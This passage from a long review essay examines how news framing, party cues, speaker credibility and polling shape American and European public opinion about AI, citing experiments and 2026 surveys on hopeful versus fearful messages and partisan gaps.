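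If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is common for questions of this kind, support of 58% would have fallen to about 42% with the fearful article and risen to about 63% with the hopeful one. By this rough estimate, the articles had about five times the effect of the single sentences in both directions.

Some of that power may come from the choice of participants. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had nothing to read, so it lost nobody this way and ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two groups given articles. If the three groups started out the same size, the rule removed more than a third of the people given an article, and those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI. Most people need more than 30 seconds to read 400 words, so the rule removed only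 the least attentive, but newspaper readers are free to stop that early.

Short news items had little effect in a German experiment on factory robots that work alongside people. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 people a headline and three to five sentences about accidents, jobs or workers' autonomy. Readers of the favourable versions rated the robots' overall value at 60.0% of the scale, and readers of the unfavourable versions at 56.8%. The two groups described the articles very differently, especially as positive or negative and as reassuring or frightening, so they noticed the slant even though it barely changed their ratings of the robots. Everyone read either a favourable or an unfavourable version, so the experiment can't show whether the favourable ones raised opinions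 or the unfavourable ones lowered them.

People's existing views can also outweigh what they read. In Belgium, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about government AI projects changed people's trust and their support for the projects. Prior attitudes to government, privacy and AI mattered more than the information did.

### Matching the question to the text

A short text can have a large effect on people's answers if the question that follows is on the same topic. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into groups that read a single paragraph and a control group that read nothing. The hopeful paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The fearful one said that adding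 AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland.

Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5. The hopeful paragraph raised ratings by 20.5 points and the fearful one lowered them by 29.4. Relative to the length of the scale, both effects are larger than those of the 400-word articles. But the fearful paragraph lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by only 10.5 points, and the hopeful one made no clear difference to them.

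The table compares the main results of the two American experiments, with each effect expressed as a share of the full answer scale. Greater support for regulation counts as a move against AI.

| What people rated | Experiment | Hopeful text: move towards AI | Fearful text: move against AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | Brodeur | 10% | 15% |
| AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas | Palm | 7% | 13% |
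| Further development of AI | Palm | 4% | 11% |
| AI's effect on humanity | Brodeur | No clear effect | 5% |
| Regulation of AI | Palm | No clear effect | 4% |
| Environmental regulation of AI companies | Brodeur | No clear effect | 3% |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | Brodeur | 8% | 3% |
| An AI thermostat instead of an ordinary one | Brodeur | 6% | No clear effect |

The texts changed people's beliefs about what AI does the most and their views on regulation the least. People may accept that AI uses a lot of electricity and still oppose new rules for companies because they distrust regulators or worry about prices, and the texts gave them no reason to reconsider those views. Support for regulation was also already fairly high in the environmental experiment, at about 42 on the scale from −100 to 100.

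In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people who read the fearful paragraph expected to use chatbots less over the next six months than the control group did, by 9.3 points on the 200-point scale, while the hopeful paragraph had no effect. This suggests that pessimism can deter adoption, although they conclude from the results for household appliances that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The simplest explanation is that each text mainly affected the products it described. The hopeful paragraph was about energy in buildings and made people keener on AI thermostats, while the fearful one mentioned ChatGPT and put people off chatbots.

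That explanation is incomplete, because the paragraph about buildings also raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. Some seem to have treated "AI" as a single thing that is good or bad. Reading either paragraph also left people feeling less well informed about AI and the environment than those who had read nothing, perhaps because it made them realise how much there was to know.

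### New facts and new emphasis

Most of these experiments changed the facts as well as the frame. Someone who learns that AI in every search would use as much electricity as Ireland has new information, so we would expect her answer to change. Brauner and colleagues went further and gave readers contradictory claims, telling some that serious injuries would fall by 30% and others that they would rise by 30%. A difference in opinion afterwards therefore partly shows that people believe what they read in the news.

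Changing the language while keeping the facts has had much less effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues made two versions of articles explaining chatbots and the systems that recommend films and products. One version described the models in human terms, such as by remarking that nobody understands how they "think", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The 718 people who read these articles answered questions about AI before and afterwards, and the wording made little or no difference to most of their answers.

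Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one warning that it might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were much more negative about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change. More surprisingly, it was unclear whether their views on people losing control of AI had changed. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after, which makes a change harder to detect. The researchers also compared this group only with its own earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from answering similar questions twice.

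Wording may matter more for trust. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany on AI as a source of scientific information. In one, 862 people read a news-style article on the subject. They trusted AI more if the article presented it as progress rather than a risk, and if it described AI in machine-like terms. In the other, 868 people talked to a chatbot. The hopeful frame increased their trust only indirectly, by making them less afraid, and human-like touches increased it instead of machine-like ones. All these effects were modest.

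### Whether fear outweighs hope

Fearful texts have usually changed general attitudes more than hopeful ones. In both Bingaman's experiment and Palm's, the fearful text lowered support for developing AI about three times as much as the hopeful one raised it. In Palm's experiment, only the fearful article affected attitudes to science and technology more broadly. Confidence that science can solve problems fell by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale, and agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI rose by 0.31.

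Pessimism also had the larger effect in a study of political statements. In late 2024 Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy saw an optimistic statement, a pessimistic one or none. Each statement was about 130 words long and came from a fictitious politician. The optimistic one promised higher productivity and new jobs, while the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons". The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 64%, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The pessimistic statement also raised the share who mentioned job losses as a reason for their view by 12.1 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.9 points.

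The question probably weakened the effect of the optimistic speech. The politician promised policies to promote AI, so someone the speech convinced could answer that politicians should intervene, meaning that they should help the industry. Effects also varied in size between countries. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by almost 11 points in Italy but by less than 3 in Germany, where the increase could be due to chance.

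In the environmental experiment, hopeful texts had a larger effect than fearful ones on what people would buy and subsidise. Which kind has the larger effect depends partly on what people are asked to decide, and perhaps also on how soon they expect the effects. Choi (2023) found that people saw greater risks, but not greater benefits, when a text described AI's impact as near instead of distant. If that holds more generally, a near date strengthens a warning about jobs more than it strengthens a promise to cure cancer.

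These results don't establish that people are naturally more sensitive to bad news about AI, because nobody has made sure that the hopeful and fearful texts were equally strong. "As much electricity as Ireland" is more striking than an 8% saving by 2050. A promise that AI will save a reader's mother from cancer might have affected readers more than either. Researchers could settle this by having one sample rate the strength of dozens of hopeful and fearful arguments, then testing pairs with equal ratings on another sample.

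Critics of catastrophic warnings suspect that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. People saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, about AI's immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more than catastrophes did.

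So one fear did not displace another among individual readers. Newspapers and governments may be different, because they have limited space and time for each issue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which leaves open whether catastrophic warnings draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from current problems.

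### Sixty-five good examples

In September 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,522 US adults about their trust in AI and showed them 65 real examples of its benefits. The share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. Scribner (2026) reported the results in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* for Axios, which had exclusive access to the poll.

The examples were concrete and mostly about saving lives or money. An AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs had flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk and helped connect them with care. Another at the Mayo Clinic had found pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. A warning system at Johns Hopkins had cut deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by about 20%. For each of the five most persuasive examples, between 54% and 56% of people said it made them trust AI somewhat or a lot more.

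The percentages Scribner calls "bumps" are the shares of respondents who said an example made them trust AI more, not increases in the share who trust AI. 56% said this about the veterans example alone, but the share who trust AI rose by only 14 points after all 65 examples, so most of that 56% presumably either trusted AI already or still did not trust it at the end. People are also poor judges of what has changed their minds, and it is easy to say "yes" when a pollster asks whether a tool that saves veterans makes you trust AI more.

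The 14-point rise is too large to be a sampling error, given a margin of about three points. But Scribner mentions no control group of people who answered the trust question twice without seeing the examples, so some of the rise may come from being asked again rather than from the examples. After 65 success stories, participants could also guess what the pollster was looking for, and some may have answered accordingly. A control group that read 65 texts on something else would have helped to separate these effects, as would using different people for the "before" and "after" figures.

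Even with a perfect control group, participants would still have seen only favourable examples. Newspapers don't print 65 stories in a row about AI's successes without also covering the lawsuits, the false answers and the electricity bills. Even if the whole 14-point rise was genuine, it took 65 examples to produce, or about a fifth of a point each, although the first few probably produced most of it. Showing people ten successes and ten failures would better indicate what they would think if they knew more about AI.

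Morning Consult's regular polling shows a different pattern outside the experiment. Laughlin writes in *The AI Trust Report* that Americans are "souring on AI" even as they find more uses for it and recognise its practical benefits, and that the industry is now among the least trusted that the company tracks. If learning about benefits were enough to win trust, these trends should not appear together. The September poll therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline. Many people who distrust AI in general have not ruled out trusting it, and they find arguments about specific medical and safety uses the most persuasive straight after reading them.

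### When people hear both sides

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when opposing frames compete. They asked adults and students about limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They had other people rate the strength of various arguments, then gave participants different combinations of strong and weak ones.

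A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but an equally strong argument from the other side largely cancelled it out. A strong argument also tended to beat a weak one, even if people met the weak one more than once. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it, and that the quality of a frame matters more than how often people hear it. (This does not contradict the research on repetition, which measures whether a statement seems true and not whether it seems important.)

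Few researchers have tested competing frames on AI. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, used real Twitter posts, which are close to what people ordinarily see. In December 2022 they showed 1,035 Americans one of four posts about AI image generators, or none. In one post, a company founder insisted that AI art was real art. In another, an artist said he was extremely concerned. CNN reported that artists whose work had been used to train AI were furious, and *The New York Times* gave both sides of a dispute over an AI image that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The study found that particular posts could influence opinions of the technology, but the posts also differed in their authors and pictures, so the effects can't be attributed to framing alone.

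Battiston and colleagues included a balanced speech, in which the politician described both the new jobs and the lost ones. If hope and fear carried equal weight, this speech should have raised demand for intervention by about 2 points, midway between the effects of the other two speeches. It raised demand by 4 points. The fearful half may have weighed more, but chance could explain a gap of this size. The politician in the balanced speech also promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, which gave people two reasons to want intervention.

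The speeches mostly affected people who disagreed with them. The optimistic version reduced concern about jobs among pessimists, and the pessimistic version increased it mainly among optimists. Under Zaller's theory, both groups should have resisted more, but they may not have noticed that the speech conflicted with their views, because the invented politician had no party. A simpler reason is also that people who already gave job losses as a reason for government action couldn't give it more often after the pessimistic speech, so only optimists could become more concerned by this measure.

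If this pattern holds in everyday life, a mixture of hopeful and fearful news should make people's opinions more alike and leave the average roughly unchanged. The flat trend in the Pew Research Center's surveys since 2023 fits this prediction, but the trend would also be flat if the coverage had no effect on anyone.

### What remains after a few weeks

In everyday life, people rarely see opposing messages, such as a promise and a warning, at the same time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks and found that most people gave too much weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the first message as they read it formed an opinion at once and held on to it, so the earlier message influenced them more.

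The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign in Texas, which let Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw choose at random when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in different parts of the state. They interviewed voters throughout. Their paper, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), reports that the advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but that it disappeared within two weeks after they stopped. Voters may have firmer views of a governor than of AI, which would help them return to their old opinion.

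Battiston and colleagues have the clearest evidence that such effects fade in the case of AI. A couple of months after the speeches, they surveyed 2,991 of their participants again and found no differences in policy preferences between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, they could easily have missed a remaining effect of three or four points. But they saw no sign of one, and the original effects were not much larger. Donald Trump was also elected and the German government fell between the two surveys, and either event might have made people forget a short speech about robots.

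How much the larger effects matter depends on how quickly they fade. By the estimate above, Palm's fearful article might have reduced support by 16 points. If half of that effect disappeared every week, 8 points would remain after one week and 1 point after four. That rate is invented, and nobody has published a series of weekly measurements for an AI message. The effects of facts may last longer than those of frames. Battiston and colleagues cite the economist Stefanie Stantcheva's conclusion that giving people information has more lasting effects than bringing a subject to mind. This suggests that the comparison with Ireland could affect attitudes for longer than a speech about the march of technology.

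Because these effects fade quickly, a company can't publish one moving article about cured patients and expect the goodwill to last until a legislature votes on a data centre a year later. It would need to publish close to the vote or keep repeating the message until then, and its opponents can do the same.

### From opinions to actions

Framing changes opinions more than it changes behaviour. In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

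The petition results in Battiston's experiment fit this pattern, since calming people seems to have been easier than rousing them. After reading a speech, participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions, which called for policies to promote AI, to protect workers from it or to do both. The pessimistic speech had increased demand for government action, but it did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic speech made them 3 points less willing, mostly because fewer chose the petition to protect workers, and the balanced speech had a similar effect.

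Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. Of those 320 people, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not link these signatures to the speeches, so it is unclear whether any of the speeches changed what people did. The link appeared only on the survey's last page, some time after people had made their choice, which may have reduced the number of signatures.

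The other experiments on AI measured only opinions and intentions. People who said they would prefer an AI thermostat did not have to pay for one or persuade a landlord to install it. Brodeur and colleagues cite Bergquist and colleagues (2023), who analysed more than 430 studies of attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour and found that the attempts increased it by 2 to 12 percentage points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, while education, the method most like a news article, was among the least effective.

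## How much depends on who is speaking

In most of the framing experiments, the hopeful and fearful texts came from an unnamed journalist or an invented politician without a party, but in everyday life people usually know who is talking. When Donald Trump calls the dangers of AI a hoax and Dario Amodei calls them urgent, listeners can respond to the two men as well as their arguments.

A speaker's credibility depends on whether listeners think he is informed and honest. Amodei knows how AI works, but his company sells it, so someone may respect his knowledge and doubt his honesty. A speaker can also persuade through group loyalty, when the listener cares mainly about whether he is on her side. A Trump voter may adopt Trump's view of AI without believing that Trump has studied it.

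The effects of credibility and loyalty are hard to separate, because people tend to think their own side is better informed and more honest. A Democrat who shares a Democratic senator's view of AI may trust his judgment or may simply dislike agreeing with Republicans, and she would give a pollster the same answer either way. Her motive should become clearer if she learns something that damages the senator's credibility. She should stop following him if she had trusted his judgment, but defend him if she was acting from loyalty.

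### The case for strong party cues

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without party labels, liberal students preferred the generous policy and conservative students the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they followed their own party almost regardless of the policy's content. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

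In two experiments on immigration and energy, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that people who saw the parties as polarised relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments. If that applies to AI, a good argument about safety testing could become much less persuasive once the parties take opposite sides.

People may also respond to the position of a party they don't support. *Party Cues in the News* (2020) compared American news coverage of climate change with public scepticism about it between 1986 and 2014. Statements by leading politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Democrats may have made some Republicans more sceptical by speaking about climate change. *Partisan cueing and preferences for fiscal integration in the European Union* (2025) used parties' real positions in a five-country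 experiment on joint European debt and found that people responded both to their own party and to its rivals.

### Party cues in ordinary news

Experimenters studying party cues often write their own short articles, which make each party's position unmistakable and give readers little else to go on. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) tested whether the cues work as well in real journalism. He took 70 news articles about political proposals, made a second version of each without the party cues, and showed the articles to representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The cues had "mostly modest effects" on people's opinions of the policies.

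Real articles often have subtle or ambiguous party cues, and they contain more information about the policy, which seems to make a difference. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues but thinking harder did not. So if voters know only which party proposed an AI bill, those who think hard about it may rely on their party as much as those who hardly think about it.

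However, Skytte's result does not rule out a strong party influence on opinion. Readers who know where Republicans stand on immigration still know it when an article leaves out the word "Republican." His comparison therefore measures the effect of one more reminder, which could be very small because parties have already shaped opinion over many years. Fewer readers know the parties' positions on a newer subject such as AI, so they can learn more from a clear party cue, but reporters can provide one only if the parties have clear positions.

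Party cues also vary in strength from one experiment to another. In *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, Osmundsen attributes this partly to how much policy information the articles contain, how difficult the issue is and how polarised the parties are. An effect found in an experiment on taxes may therefore not hold for AI.

### When lobbyists are behind a party's position

Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, tested what happens when people have a reason to distrust their own party. Republicans and Democrats read one of three main versions of a policy proposal. The first did not mention the parties. The second said the reader's party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. The third added a paragraph claiming that lobbying or campaign donations lay behind the party's position.

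The first experiment, with 1,013 people, was about handing air traffic control to a private non-profit agency. Two more, with 1,582 and 2,460 people, were about state taxes. Across the three, people's support for a proposal rose by about 8% of the answer scale when they learned that their own party backed it. Adding the claim about lobbying cut that effect roughly in half.

Democrats became less willing to follow their party even when labour unions had done the lobbying, and Republicans even when companies had. If people were using their party as a guide to good policy, lobbying by a group they liked should have troubled them less. In the third experiment, people who read about the lobbying still expected the policy to turn out about as well as those who read only the party's position. Robison suggests that people dislike being used by self-serving leaders, even when they might benefit from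 the policy.

A fourth experiment, with 1,027 people in September 2020, did not clearly confirm the finding. The party cue raised support by 12% of the scale without the claim about lobbying and by 10% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Party loyalty may have been unusually strong so close to a presidential election, but the experiment can't establish that. When Robison combined all four experiments, the party cue still had about half as much effect on people who also read about lobbying.

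This could weaken party cues about AI in particular, because the industry has become a large political donor. A voter who hears that her party opposes new rules for AI may soon also hear how much AI companies gave to its candidates. In two of the experiments, Robison also tested a version in which the party had consulted experts and the public, which generally made people more willing to follow it. A party that wants to lead opinion on AI may therefore benefit from showing how it reached its position.

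### Different conclusions from the same facts

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to fit the loyalties or opinions one already has. Someone who admires business might remember the benefits from a balanced article about a new technology, while someone who distrusts business remembers the dangers. If so, giving both of them accurate information could make them disagree more.

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested this with nanotechnology, which means making materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Among Americans who had heard at least something about it, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Some researchers concluded that support would grow as more people learned about the technology.

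In a study in December 2006, about 1,500 people read only a short definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the definition, a paragraph on the technology's benefits and a paragraph on its risks. The benefits included stronger materials, better treatments and cheaper energy. The risks included harm to people who breathed in the particles, and invisible monitoring devices. The researchers also asked participants whether they preferred a hierarchical or an equal society, and whether they put the individual or the community first.

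| Participants | Rating after the definition only | Rating after benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Favour hierarchy and the individual | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Favour equality and the community | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Ratings run from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The information did not change the average rating, but it moved the ratings of people with opposing values in opposite directions.

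This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Each shift was only about 5% of the scale, and the information group contained perhaps 90 people of each cultural type. The researchers also used a lenient statistical test, which counted only differences in the direction they had predicted.

But the study gives a good reason to doubt that knowledge creates support. People who had heard of nanotechnology also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have made them less afraid of mad cow disease. As Dan Kahan explained in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), technology enthusiasts tend to hear about new technologies first. The same could be true of frequent chatbot users.

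It is less certain that motivated reasoning drove the two groups apart. Someone who has seen companies hide the dangers of their products has reason to take a warning about harmful particles more seriously. She and a business owner could both reason carefully and reach opposite conclusions because their experiences differ.

The same research group then varied who was speaking. In Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, about 800 people read arguments for suspending or continuing the development of nanotechnology until researchers knew more about its risks. The arguments came from invented university experts. All had similar qualifications, but photographs and the titles of their books suggested different values. One expert had written *The War on American Manhood*, for example, and another *People Before Profit!*

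When an egalitarian expert called for suspension and a hierarchical one for development, egalitarian and hierarchical readers moved further apart than they did without named experts. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarian readers became the more favourable group. The gap almost disappeared when readers were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side. The speaker's values therefore influenced readers more than any natural fit between the arguments and the readers' own values.

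Real experts rarely make their values this obvious, so the effect is probably smaller when a newspaper quotes a professor than it was in the experiment. Still, the result suggests why AI safety campaigners might want allies in both parties. A conservative who calls for safety testing could reach people who would distrust the same request from a progressive.

In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (2009, final version 2011), Druckman and Bolsen studied people's loyalty to their own earlier opinions. Their experiments dealt with genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon with possible uses in energy production. Arguments that cited facts were hardly more persuasive than arguments without them. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts in ways that favoured it.

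This gives early messages an advantage, since people use their first opinion to judge what comes later. It may also make better information about AI less effective. A report on a successful cancer trial could reassure someone who already likes AI, while an opponent might see it as a company's attempt to distract from lost jobs. The effect should be weaker among people who have no clear opinion yet, and the large differences between polls about AI suggest there are many such people.

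### Attaching names to messages about AI

To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, researchers have to vary both. They could attribute the same warning about AI to a company head, a professor, a Democrat, a Republican or nobody, and then do the same with a promise. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) presents a similar design, which randomly varies the content and source of messages about racial bias, automated jobs and the social effects of chatbots, and then measures support for regulation.

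*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) treats the chatbot as the speaker. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's mind in a short conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that the chatbot's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added Sam Altman's possible political ties and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party.

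Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning, by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning thus made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Most of the stronger warning's effect came from the claim that ChatGPT favoured the other side. The details about Altman seem to have added little, because the difference between the two warnings is small enough to be due to chance.

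People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Ordinary doubts about a biased source could explain much of this result. It does look like loyalty, since people who merely thought the source unreliable might have ignored it. But if loyalty were the cause, we would expect the warning to have a larger effect on strong partisans and on people who particularly distrusted the other party, and it had no clearly larger effect on either group.

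ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect after the warning. The experiment was about economic opinions, so it can't show how much a party label would weaken a promise about AI. But the stronger warning slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots as a source of reliable information. Politicians who accuse AI of bias may therefore change attitudes to the technology itself, much as feelings about Elon Musk affected people's views of Grok.

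### Democrats and Republicans in late 2026

AI began as a bipartisan issue among American politicians. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support across party lines, partly because neither party had yet claimed the issue. Only about 2% of invited legislators took part in the survey, but the case studies were consistent with its results. They also suggest that academics can help keep the support of both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives can provoke opposition from one party.

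By October 2026 the public's views on AI clearly differed by party, but the parties' supporters did not take opposite sides. Most of the answers in the table come from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The answer on the speed of development comes from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

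| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |

About two weeks after Trump ridiculed the warnings about AI, more than half of Republicans told AP-NORC that the technology was developing too quickly, so they had not simply adopted his position. He may still have influenced some Republicans, because nobody knows what the figure would have been if he had stayed silent or joined the call to slow down.

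The gaps between the parties also suggest that party leaders are only part of the explanation. Trump specifically mocked the idea of machines getting rid of humanity, but the parties differed nearly twice as much over inequality as over extinction, and they were arguing about inequality long before AI. (The contrast is weaker in relative terms, because few people in either party see a high risk of extinction.) AP-NORC found that Democrats cared more about environmental harm and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with China, but the two sides largely agreed on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. People seem to be applying existing political values to AI, as participants in the nanotechnology study did.

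A survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada also found that beliefs about AI's economic effects align with political preferences. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred help for workers to adapt. Dolan suggests that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views when they apply old political ideas to a new technology. The survey can't show that, because voters could also have chosen their party for the same reasons they like or fear AI.

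Neither party has convinced the public that it can handle AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI.

In a *New York Times*/Siena poll that month, 42% of voters trusted the Republicans more on AI and 40% the Democrats, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). That means 82% chose a party, compared with 44% of adults in the AP-NORC survey. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options, since AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party or both equally. The two polls also had different parties ahead, but both leads were within the margin of error. Navigator Research's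 *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage in early October, again with many people unsure or trusting neither.

The parties' messages were confusing. Rothschild describes the Democrats as lacking a common plan and some Republicans as more cautious than Trump. At the end of September, Trump met company heads and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risks a hoax. Voters can hardly follow their party's position when it is unclear. If the parties settle on clear and opposing positions, the experiments on polarisation suggest that their supporters will rely on those positions more, though Skytte's results suggest that an individual news story will still change few minds.

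### Company heads who warn about their own product

Speakers often seem more credible when they argue against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded readers when he said the courts needed more power, which could only hurt people like him, but he was much less persuasive when he said they needed less.

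Journalists present warnings from AI companies in a similar way. Ortutay and Sanders write that "even leaders of the companies" developing the most advanced AI want a slowdown. The word "even" suggests that these leaders would deny the danger if they could.

How much a listener should learn from such a warning depends on how likely she thinks the company head would be to give it if AI were safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and believes he would warn the public 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. Hearing the warning should then raise her estimate to 60%. But if she thinks he would give the same warning 40% of the time even if AI were safe, because it attracts attention or leads to rules that burden his rivals, her estimate should rise only to about 27%. Two reasonable people can therefore learn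 very different amounts from the same warning.

Continuing to build the technology damages a speaker's credibility in a different way. It may make people doubt that Amodei means what he says, though it doesn't make him less knowledgeable. He can answer that others would build AI anyway, and less carefully, but this will convince only people who already believe that he is more careful than his rivals. A pause that costs his company money is better evidence of sincerity, because someone who only wanted attention would have less reason to accept the loss.

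A warning can also convince people of a danger while making them trust the speaker less. Someone may believe AI is dangerous because the people who know it best say it is, and also think those people are reckless because they keep building it. No published experiment appears to have measured both judgments by attributing the same warning to the head of an AI company and to an expert with no stake in an AI company.

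Robison's participants could expect a policy to work and still withdraw support when they suspected that somebody had bought it. Similarly, a voter could believe Amodei about the danger and still oppose the rules he proposes because she thinks they would protect his company from competition. A pollster would have to ask her about the danger, the rules and Amodei separately to find out whether his warning had worked.

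## Which promises people believe: cures more than cheap goods

A woman whose mother has Alzheimer's disease hears the head of a company promise that AI will cure it. She may hope for a cure without thinking it likely, or think it likely but doubt that her mother's insurer would pay for the drug. She may even expect her mother to get the drug and still not trust the company with decisions about the technology. Her answer to a pollster will depend on whether the question is about her hopes, her expectations, the benefit to her family or her trust in the company.

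Large majorities of Americans welcome the benefits that AI companies promise. But of the many areas pollsters have asked about, medical research is the only one where most people expect AI to do good, and far fewer think patients will be healthier as a result.

### The one benefit most Americans expect

In its 2026 panel study, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents not counted in a row of the table answered "equal".

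| Area | Positive | Negative | Unsure | Asked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | 10% | February–March |
| Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% | 17% | February–March |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | 7% | June–July |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | 17% | February–March |
| Creative arts | 22% | 43% | 10% | February–March |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | 26% | February–March |
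| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% | 14% | February–March |
| Environmental protection | 15% | 48% | 15% | June–July |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% | 30% | February–March |
| Accuracy of news and online information | 12% | 51% | 9% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% | 7% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | 12% | June–July |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | 8% | June–July |

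Positive answers about medical research outnumbered negative ones by 41 percentage points. In the other 12 areas, more people expected harm than good. Negative answers led by 19 points on the economy and by 24 points on household utility costs. Annenberg asked about both in the same weeks as medical research, so a change in the news can't explain the difference.

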